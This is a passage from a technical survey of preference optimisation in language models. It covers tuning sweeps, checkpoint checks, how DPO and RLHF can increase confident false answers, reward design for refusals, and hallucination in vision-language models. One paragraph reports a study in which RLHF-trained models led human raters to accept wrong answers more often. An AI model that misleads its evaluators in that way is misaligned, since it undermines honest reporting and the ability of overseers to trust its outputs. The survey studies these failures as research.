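*Antislop* (2025) comes closer to measuring the text itself. The researchers used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, and scored its long-form writing at four values of β. At β = 1.0, the most cautious setting, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the training suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, it suppressed more of them but quality was markedly lower, a trade-off that a margin would not have shown.

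The *Clinical Expertise* study tested three values of β for a model that writes nursing notes and concluded that 0.05 was best, based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The average perplexities were 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12, each with a spread of about 2.9. Differences that small are a weak basis for choosing β, and perplexity would not reveal a fluent sentence with the wrong dose.

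### A procedure for detecting bad settings

A sweep meant to find failures should use a logarithmic grid, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. For DPO, a reasonable grid might be 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Six evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.3 would miss the whole region where Mistral-7B's logic score changed sign. β and the learning rate can partly compensate for each other, so a sweep should vary them together. Three learning rates for each β would make 18 runs. If the best run lies at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending.

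Partial runs can reduce the compute needed for a sweep. In the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. But a partial run can't rule out a late collapse like those in the *ECHO* experiments, so the settings that pass the first selection still need full-length runs.

Developers should run more seeds wherever a measurement changes suddenly between neighbouring settings. Pollanen recommends at least three near any performance peak. If a setting fails in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 70% with one run, 34% with three and 17% with five.

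At every checkpoint, the developer can have the model answer a fixed set of new prompts, record six measurements, and compare them with the starting model's results.

| Measurement | Failure it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | A policy that has moved very far, or has hardly learned | Whether the movement made the text better or worse |
| Answer length | Near-empty answers, padding, answers that run to the limit | Errors in answers of normal length |
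| Preferred answer's log-probability | Likelihood displacement | Whether the lost probability went to good or bad answers |
| Repetition within answers | Loops | Word salad, and breakdown that varies its wording |
| Starting model's likelihood of the new text | Word salad and rare tokens | Fluent false statements, and some loops |
| Factuality test, with refusals counted separately | Invented facts | Broken text on other kinds of prompt |

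The length limit should be generous enough to reveal loops that begin late in an answer. For summaries and other tasks with a source, the factuality test should also compare the answer with that source.

Several of these measurements can also change for harmless reasons. A sudden change, or several measurements worsening together, is a reason to read a sample of answers.

The preference margin can show whether the model is learning from its preference pairs, but it is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint because it can grow while the model's own writing gets worse. It is safer to discard the checkpoints that fail the checks above, then have people or a grader not used in training compare the answers the rest generate.

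## Confident false answers to factual questions

Of the checks in the previous section, only the factuality test would catch a wrong date in a well-written paragraph. Such errors are most likely when a model answers from memory, without a document or search results.

Preference optimisation can make confident false answers more frequent. Raters and reward models tend to favour long, detailed and assured answers, and every extra detail can be wrong. A reward model may also lack the information needed to check the answers it scores. If grading recognises only right and wrong answers, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

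### More detail and more errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training that favours fuller answers. They trained Llama-2 70B with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. The SFT model scored how well each answer followed its instruction. After DPO, the model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval, a standard test of helpfulness.

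The researchers then had both models write biographies of 183 people and answer two sets of factual questions, one from AlpacaEval and one called FAVA. They scored the answers by automatically checking the claims in them.

| Prompts | Stage | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 1,221 |
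| Biographies | DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 1,494 |
| AlpacaEval facts | SFT | 16.7 | 29.0 | 38.6% | 969 |
| AlpacaEval facts | DPO | 22.9 | 34.6 | 41.6% | 1,586 |
| FAVA | SFT | 21.2 | 25.8 | 54.4% | 912 |
| FAVA | DPO | 28.1 | 26.8 | 52.9% | 1,540 |

The number of false claims rose on all three sets, but the share of correct claims fell on only two. The share is an average over answers, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two counts. DPO made the model say more, and how much of the addition was false depended on the subject. The biographies grew by 22% and their false claims by 31%, whereas the FAVA answers grew by 69% and their false claims by only 4%.

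SFT reduced factual accuracy more than DPO did. The pre-trained model, prompted with a few sample biographies, got 53.1% of its claims right. Accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points after SFT and by another 2.4 after DPO. Anyone who compared only the pre-trained model with the finished assistant would have attributed the whole decline to preference optimisation.

Readers can also find the resulting errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. RLHF did not make the models better at either task, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. Neither task tests recall, so the study is better evidence about the limits of raters than about what models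 remember. But if raters accept wrong answers this often, a reward model trained on their comparisons will also learn to reward wrong answers.

### Preferred answers full of unfamiliar facts

An obvious remedy is to build preference pairs in which the more accurate answer wins. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama-2 7B and biographies of 500 people, and found that the source of the accurate answer mattered a great deal.

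Researchers gave a copy of a language model a search tool for writing biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the original model, without the tool, to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own.

| Model | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained model with search | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
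| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on search-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate of the model's own biographies preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, search-assisted preferred to the model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training the model on better biographies made the biographies it wrote much worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the search-assisted texts contained facts the model had not learned. Five hundred biographies can teach a model to include precise dates and places, but not the correct ones for people who appear only in the test. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, because the model had generated the rejected answers but not the preferred ones. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

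*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general explanation, based on "unfamiliar" questions, which the pre-trained model usually gets wrong when prompted with a few examples. During fine-tuning, the model cannot link these questions to their answers, but it can still reduce its loss by learning the kind of answer they tend to have. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

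One model was trained on multiple-choice exam questions, where the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Its predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. A second model was trained on trivia questions, with the answers to unfamiliar examples changed to "I don't know", and it gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its refusals did not track familiarity.

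*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing two reasoning models, each with 7 billion parameters, before and after DPO. Each training pair ranked a correct answer from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 above the small model's own wrong answer. The test used 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for language models. Before DPO, one of the two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave 5 right answers and 234 wrong ones, and refused 61 questions. After DPO, it gave 12 right answers and 264 wrong ones, and refused 24 questions. It answered 37 more questions than before and gave 30 more wrong answers.

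The other model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, changed in much the same way. But unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause. Every preferred answer in these pairs attempted the question, so the training also taught the models that refusing is never the better choice.

### Reward models that misjudge what they do not know

A reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, and Kang and colleagues showed that these can undermine training meant to improve accuracy. In their experiments, a biography earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of guessing a person's birthplace correctly. Including the guess is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 points on average, so leaving it out is better. But a reward model that scores any plausible birthplace as true will award 2 points every time, and the policy will learn to include a guess.

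Whether a reward model overrates unfamiliar claims depends on its training data. Kang and colleagues built a reward model on Llama-2 7B and trained it on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5, which had learned more facts than Llama-2 7B. The data therefore contained many true claims that had high scores but that the reward model could not verify, and it came to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. They trained a second reward model on text by Llama-2 7B itself, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were usually false and so mostly had low scores. They call this second model a conservative reward model.

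| Training of Llama-2 7B | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward also wrote at least as many true claims as the SFT model, so it did not improve its percentage of true claims merely by writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The conservative model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

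The experiment used training labels from an automatic fact-checker, so it does not involve human preferences. Human raters would probably make the problem worse, since a rater who does not look up an obscure birthplace has no more evidence about it than the reward model has.

### The loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. On a subset of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

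Pre-training trains a model to give each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs. RLHF with a small β can raise an answer's probability from 50% to nearly 100% because its reward is slightly higher, as in the earlier worked example. The probability then reflects how well the answer scores rather than how likely it is to be true.

A model may retain information about its uncertainty even when its answers sound confident. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence several RLHF-trained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Training may not have encouraged the models to express uncertainty in ordinary answers.

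### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (September 2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests of language models encourage guessing. They say errors begin in pre-training, because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen them once or never will get many of them wrong. They think these errors persist after later training because most influential benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

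Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" still earns zero. A model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident for c = 1, or more than 75% confident for c = 3. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

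The same reasoning applies to any reward that assigns separate values R₊, R₀ and R₋ to correct answers, refusals and wrong answers. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model's confidence is above (R₀ − R₋)/(R₊ − R₋). Kang and colleagues compared two such rewards on trivia and exam questions. *TruthRL* (2025) rewards a refusal more than an error and less than a correct answer, and Ren and colleagues gave refusals a positive reward.

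| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty of c = 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Kang and colleagues, refusal penalised | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, refusal neutral | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Ren and colleagues, refusal rewarded | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Ren and colleagues, refusal penalised | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

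Kang and colleagues' models largely matched the predictions in the last column. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for refusing guessed at random more often, while the one with no refusal penalty refused more often. Both models lost the same amount for a wrong answer, so discouraging guesses depends on how much more an error is penalised than a refusal.

OpenAI illustrated the effect of grading with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small GPT-5 reasoning model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of 0.05 points for each error would reverse the order, and with a penalty of 3 points (c = 3) both models would score below one that refused every question.

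The GPT-5 model also tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, against 24% for o4-mini. The comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the two models differ in much besides how OpenAI graded them during training.

### Objections to the guessing argument

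The argument is about benchmark scores, which influence a model only indirectly. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores, but preference optimisation trains on the judgements of raters or a reward model. The incentive to guess is most direct when an automatic checker grades each answer as right or wrong during reinforcement learning. In preference training, the incentive depends on how often raters choose a confident guess over an honest refusal, which benchmark rules do not determine.

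A threshold also helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. After Ren and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with the 67% threshold, it still attempted 59% of the SimpleQA questions and got 97% of those wrong. With accurate confidence estimates, it would have attempted hardly any.

When refusals are penalised as much as errors, answering always has a higher expected reward than refusing. Yet in experiments by Ren and colleagues, the refusal rate rose early in training before it fell and wrong answers increased. They attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors. A model evidently does not move straight to the strategy with the highest expected reward, so a short training run can be misleading about what a reward encourages.

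Some false statements concern facts that the model knows. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for the false step in wrong solutions by two versions of Qwen3-4B and asked the same model about that step as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the hallucinations, the model answered correctly, so something in the preceding reasoning had caused the error. A rule to refuse when the model lacks knowledge would do little to prevent such errors.

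That figure depends on a larger Qwen model, which located the false steps and wrote the separate questions. A separate question may also be easier to answer because it directs attention to the disputed point. The problems came from a dataset that Hu and colleagues also use for mathematical training, so the figure could be very different for questions about birthdays or court cases.

### Training that reduces false answers

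Preference optimisation can also reduce hallucination if the preferences reward accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers from a Llama-2 model, estimated their accuracy automatically, and used the estimates to form preference pairs for DPO. They reported that the resulting model made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own preference-trained version, when writing biographies, and 40% fewer when answering medical questions.

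Lin and colleagues tested a similar method on their 70-billion-parameter model. They sampled answers to factual instructions, checked the claims against retrieved documents, and preferred the answer with the largest share of correct claims. The number of false claims fell from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography and from 29.0 to 19.0 on the AlpacaEval questions. But the model was less helpful than one trained with ordinary DPO, winning only 40.8% of comparisons with it.

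The full method reduces this trade-off. For factual instructions, SFT uses the pre-trained model's own answers in place of human ones, and DPO then trains on both helpfulness pairs and accuracy pairs. The resulting model won 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model and made 28.5 false claims per biography, compared with the ordinary DPO model's 35.0. The SFT model made slightly fewer false claims, at 26.8, but also fewer correct ones. Excluding sentences such as "Of course" from the fact check was meant to refine the method but made the results worse, probably because the classifier that chose the sentences made too many mistakes.

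Ren and colleagues compared their own method, KnowRL, with others on the same two reasoning models. They reran the *TruthRL* reward, the DPO training described earlier, and Tian and colleagues' method, which they call FactTune-FS. KnowRL combines the reward in the table above with a score for the accuracy of the model's reasoning. The figures are averages over five answers to each SimpleQA question at a temperature of 0.6.

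| Training | DeepSeek model: right | Wrong | Refused | Skywork model: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 62.5% | 34.3% | 4.8% | 59.5% | 35.7% |
| DPO on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.6% | 76.3% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 81.3% | 12.9% |
| FactTune-FS | 1.7% | 61.7% | 36.5% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 54.1% |
| *TruthRL* reward | 3.2% | 50.7% | 46.1% | 4.3% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| KnowRL | 2.8% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 3.2% | 40.2% | 56.6% |

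The same starting models became more or less prone to false answers depending on what the training rewarded, which is good evidence that preference optimisation does not in itself cause hallucination. DPO determines little on its own, since both the most harmful method in the table and FactTune-FS use it. The two methods differ in where their preferred answers come from, as in Lin and colleagues' pilot study.

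The gains look smaller when measured by accuracy on the questions the models still answered. That accuracy should rise if a model has learned to refuse questions it cannot answer, but with KnowRL it went from 4.9% to 5.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 7.5% to 7.3% for the Skywork model. The refusals removed right and wrong answers in about equal proportion, which looks more like a general reluctance to answer than the sense of their own limits that Ren and colleagues describe. The reluctance did not extend to every kind of question, since both models' scores rose slightly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

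The results also depended heavily on how answers were sampled. With a single answer at temperature zero, FactTune-FS appeared to cut the DeepSeek model's wrong answers by 18 percentage points, but in the averages above the reduction was less than one point.

KnowRL's reduction in wrong answers came mainly from its reward for answers and refusals. Training with only a reward for correct formatting left the DeepSeek model wrong on 74.0% of questions. Adding the score for accurate reasoning raised this to 80.7%, while adding the reward for answers and refusals instead lowered it to 60.7%. With all three parts, the figure was 57.7%. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1 and kept everything else the same, the error rate returned to 78.7%, about where the model had started. Scoring the reasoning did little to reduce wrong answers to factual questions while the reward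 still favoured guessing over refusing.

### Reasoning models graded on their final answers

Much recent training rewards correct final answers to mathematical or factual problems, without using preferences. This is a useful comparison because it removes the influence of raters' taste for long, confident prose but keeps the incentive to guess. Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models with and without this training in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The reasoning models, which were trained this way, hallucinated more on all three benchmarks.

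The comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because in four of the six pairs the reasoning model had learned by imitating long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Its extra errors may therefore come from copying text by a model with more knowledge, as in the search-assisted biographies. When Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, they traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps.

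Rewarding a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else might encourage hallucination for three theoretical reasons. First, if the model is rarely right, most of its samples teach it nothing and the occasional success causes an outsized update. With a 1% success rate, the typical fluctuation in the update is about ten times its average size. Second, to find correct answers, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, which are often false. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't move it away from that answer.

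These points explain why learning is slow and unreliable on difficult questions. They do not show that a model becomes less truthful than before training, which the benchmark comparison requires. None of them involves refusals, although a reward that treats "I don't know" as a failure seems the simplest explanation for a rise in confident errors.

Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by measuring one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, before and after training with answer rewards. Its scores rose slightly on three benchmarks of factual accuracy, from 48.0 to 51.1 on HaluEval, from 18.5 to 19.6 on TruthfulQA and from 9.1 to 9.7 on HotpotQA. Although the training data included questions from HotpotQA, and a base model gains from any training that teaches it to answer in the expected form, the result counts against the view that answer rewards always increase hallucination.

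### A formal model of persistent falsehood

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can keep giving false answers even when its raters prefer true ones. They adapt a theory from economics about people who act sensibly on a mistaken picture of the world.

The model can give only two kinds of answer, a true one that may be less fluent or a false one that is fluent and confident. Raters approve of true answers with probability p_T and of false ones with probability p_F. The model is not given these probabilities, and it wrongly treats them as adding up to 1, as if raters rewarded either truth or fluency and more approval for one meant less for the other.

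Suppose raters approve of 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones. A model that always gives false answers sees 60% approval and concludes that true answers would get only 40%, so it continues. A model that always gives true answers sees 80% approval and also continues. A mixture settles on falsehood if more than three quarters of its answers were false to begin with. Truth is certain to win only if raters approve of true answers more than half the time and of false answers less than half the time:

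$$p_T > 0.5 > p_F$$

Without the mistaken assumption, a model would need only p_T > p_F. The theorem is therefore a reason to penalise false answers outright rather than just reward true ones slightly more.

The proof's relevance to real training depends on whether language models share the mistaken belief about raters that it assumes. Ordinary RLHF does not require a model to form any beliefs about its raters. It samples several answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so if a policy sometimes gave true answers, which score 80% against 60% for false ones, training would favour them. It is more plausible that a policy would keep giving false answers if it almost never sampled a true one, but then no mistaken belief is needed to explain the failure. Xu and colleagues also leave out refusals and partly true answers, which are the main ways a real model can avoid a confident error.

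### Published hallucination rates

Hallucination rates in deployed models have both risen and fallen. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), OpenAI reported rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. In its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 reasoning model had a rate 65% below o3's on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing available.

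Harder tests still produce high hallucination rates. *HalluHard* (February 2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and checks whether the sources they cite support their claims. The lowest hallucination rate, about 30%, came from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Newer models have since replaced all the models mentioned here. The tests also define and count hallucinations differently, so their percentages do not form a single trend.

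None of these rates isolates the effect of preference optimisation. Releases differ in size, pre-training data, reasoning training and access to search, and any of these can change how often a model is wrong. A search tool, for example, may lower the rate even if the model still invents answers as often as before when it relies on memory. Isolating the effect would require comparing the same model just before and just after preference training, without search.

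## Answers that ignore the image or document

A model that has an image or document to check its answer against can still go wrong by making too little use of it. Preference optimisation can encourage this, because a model can often learn which of two answers people preferred without using the image or document that makes the preferred answer right.

### Style as a shortcut

Vision-language models describe images and answer questions about them. To reduce hallucination, researchers often train these models with DPO on pairs of descriptions, one that matches the image and one that mentions objects that are not there. If GPT-4 wrote all the accurate descriptions and a smaller model wrote the inaccurate ones, the two sets will also differ in length, vocabulary and tone. The policy can then raise the preference margin by making GPT-4's style more probable, whatever the image shows.

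Once style alone has raised the β-scaled margin to 3, the pair has only about a tenth of its initial influence on training, so further training on it changes the policy little. Held-out pairs usually have the same difference in style, so ranking accuracy will look good. But when the model writes its own description of a kitchen, it may adopt the preferred style and add a bowl of fruit that isn't in the picture.

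*Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) gave the accurate and inaccurate answers a consistent style so that style would not identify the preferred answer. Its method, HA-DPO, also adds an SFT term to keep training stable.

### DPO with the images removed

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO uses the images at all. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images on a scale from 0 to 6. If anything, the version trained without images did slightly better.

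This suggests that DPO learned preferences that did not depend on the image. However, DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. The comparison also covers only one model and one benchmark, and two models can reach similar scores for different reasons.

To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With q for the question, m for the original image and m′ for a crop that lacks some of its information, the extra loss is

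$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid m',q)}\right]\right)$$

Both terms contain the same answer, so the model cannot use the answer's style to tell them apart. To counter likelihood displacement, the full method, mDPO, adds a term that discourages the preferred answer's probability from falling below its value in the reference model.

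The table shows the results for Bunny and the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Object HalBench counts how many of a model's image descriptions mention an object that is not in the image.

| Model | Preference training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
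| Bunny | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Ordinary DPO made LLaVA hallucinate more on one of the two benchmarks and less on the other, whereas mDPO improved both LLaVA and Bunny on both benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the image pairs. Without them, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3%. The largest gain was on questions containing a false assumption about the image, where Bunny scored 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO.

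Part of the reduction may come from the model describing less of each image. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, 37.7% of Bunny's answers contained hallucinations after mDPO, compared with 58.9% after DPO. But the answers also mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the images, 67.4% compared with 74.1%.

### Measuring what a caption adds

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, proposed a direct measure of how much a preference depends on context. Each of their training examples contains an image, a question, two answers and an accurate caption that gives extra help with the image. They compute the preference margin once with the full input x and once with x′, from which they have removed the caption:

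$$\mathrm{CPG} = M(x) - M(x')$$

M is the preference margin multiplied by β. A positive contextual preference gain (CPG) means that the caption strengthens the preference for the accurate answer. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, with DPO, SimPO and a length-corrected version of DPO. With all three methods, the gains on 2,000 training examples clustered near zero. Across models, a higher gain was associated with less hallucination.

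They call this context blindness, but a gain of zero doesn't prove that the trained model ignores the caption. The margin compares the trained model with the reference model it started from, so zero means that the caption helps both models separate the two answers about equally. Both might use captions well. The image is also present in both conditions, and a model that interprets it accurately needs the caption less.

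Their method, C²-DPO, puts the gain into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \;-\; \lambda_c \log \sigma(\mathrm{CPG}) \;+\; \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x')$$

The first term is ordinary DPO with the caption, the second rewards a larger gain, and the third is DPO without the caption. Three hypothetical policies show why the loss needs all three terms. The last column uses the weights chosen for Qwen2-VL-2B, λ_c = 0.5 and λ_u = 0.3.

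| M with caption | M without caption | Gain | DPO loss with caption | C²-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Ordinary DPO gives all three policies the same loss. The policy in the last row has the largest gain, but only because it prefers the hallucinated answer whenever the caption is missing. With the third term included, that policy scores worst of the three.

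### Hallucination rates with and without captions

Ko and colleagues compared C²-DPO with DPO on the same pairs, with and without the captions. The figures are the percentage of answers that contain hallucinations.

| Model | Preference training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | None | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | DPO without captions | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | DPO with captions | 2.5% | 17.5% |
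| Qwen2-VL-2B | C²-DPO | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 52.7% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DPO without captions | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DPO with captions | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | C²-DPO | 4.8% | 13.8% |

Compared with DPO without captions, C²-DPO reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 73% for Qwen and 82% for LLaVA. But adding captions to the training data accounted for 3.5 of the 4.4 percentage points for Qwen and 21.5 of the 22.6 for LLaVA. The paper's headline reduction of 36% for Qwen is relative to DPO with captions. If the test used 300 prompts, as in the *mDPO* experiments, that is about three answers.

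The paper also reports a 60% reduction in the share of mentioned objects that were false, but its own figures show a drop from 1.6% to 1.0%, which is a 38% reduction. It doesn't report how many of the objects in AMBER's images the answers mentioned, so shorter or more cautious descriptions may explain some of the improvement. Scores on three general tests of image understanding changed little.

Adding only one of the two new terms gave Qwen a higher Object HalBench rate than DPO with captions, at 3.5% with the gain term and 3.3% with the term for missing captions. A version that removed the image from x′ and kept the caption matched C²-DPO on Object HalBench, but its AMBER rate of 18.2% was slightly worse than that of DPO with captions. The researchers suggest that removing the image takes away the main thing an answer should depend on. The evidence for better use of captions is still stronger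 than the evidence for better use of images.

C²-DPO also works without images. In a text-only test, Ko and colleagues treated the whole prompt as the context and an empty prompt as the degraded version. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.1% to 25.9% for DPO and from 33.5% to 34.1% for SimPO. They describe this as better factual alignment, but the test measured which answer a judge preferred and did not check claims against facts or a document.

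### Preference pairs from the model's own answers

Another remedy changes where the pairs come from. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three approaches: inserting errors into a correct answer, having a person or a stronger model correct the policy's answer, and ranking two of the policy's own answers. Only the last uses fully on-policy pairs, meaning that the model about to be trained is reasonably likely to write both answers.

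Ko and colleagues' comparison includes one example of each approach, all applied to LLaVA-v1.5-7B. HallusionBench tests models on detailed visual questions and reasoning, and higher scores are better.

| Source of the pairs | Method | Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 52.7% | 35.5% | 46.9% |
| Inserted errors | POVID | 33.4% | 28.7% | 46.6% |
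| Corrected answers | HA-DPO | 37.0% | 30.9% | 47.7% |
| The model's own answers | RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 15.7% | 35.4% |

RLAIF-V, which ranks the model's own answers, produced by far the fewest hallucinated descriptions, but accuracy on HallusionBench fell by 11 points. The methods also used different datasets, so the table does not isolate the effect of on-policy pairs.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn a preferred answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, because the KL divergence would become infinite. This happens only at a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns, but very low probabilities still cause a practical difficulty. Suppose a typical description by the policy has a log-probability of −100, and one by GPT-4 has −200. If DPO raises the GPT-4 description to −170, the 30-nat rise is enough to bring the margin times β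 to 3 at β = 0.1. The gradient from that pair then becomes weak, even though the GPT-4 description is still e^70 times less likely than the policy's own.

Ranking the policy's own answers avoids this problem, but if both answers contain the same false object, as they may, the pair does nothing to discourage it. OPA-DPO, proposed by Yang and colleagues, therefore combines correction with on-policy training. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, corrects the policy's descriptions with as few changes as possible. SFT then makes the corrected and reference descriptions more likely, and DPO starts from the resulting model.

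With 4,800 training examples, OPA-DPO lowered LLaVA-v1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000. OPA-DPO also includes pairs with distorted images, like those in mDPO, so the SFT step may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, DPO worked better with the SFT step than without it.

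This resembles Ren and Sutherland's remedy of running SFT on both answers before DPO. A corrected image description mostly contains details that are visible in the picture, so the model can learn to find them there. The model had no such source in the biography experiments, where training on better-informed answers led it to invent more facts when tested on unfamiliar people.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) samples several answers from the policy and uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each is to contain a hallucination. It builds pairs from these estimates, weights them differently in DPO, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Sampling new answers each round keeps the pairs on-policy, but the classifier now serves as a reward model, so any false object it regularly misses could become more common with each round.

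### Right answers with unsupported reasons

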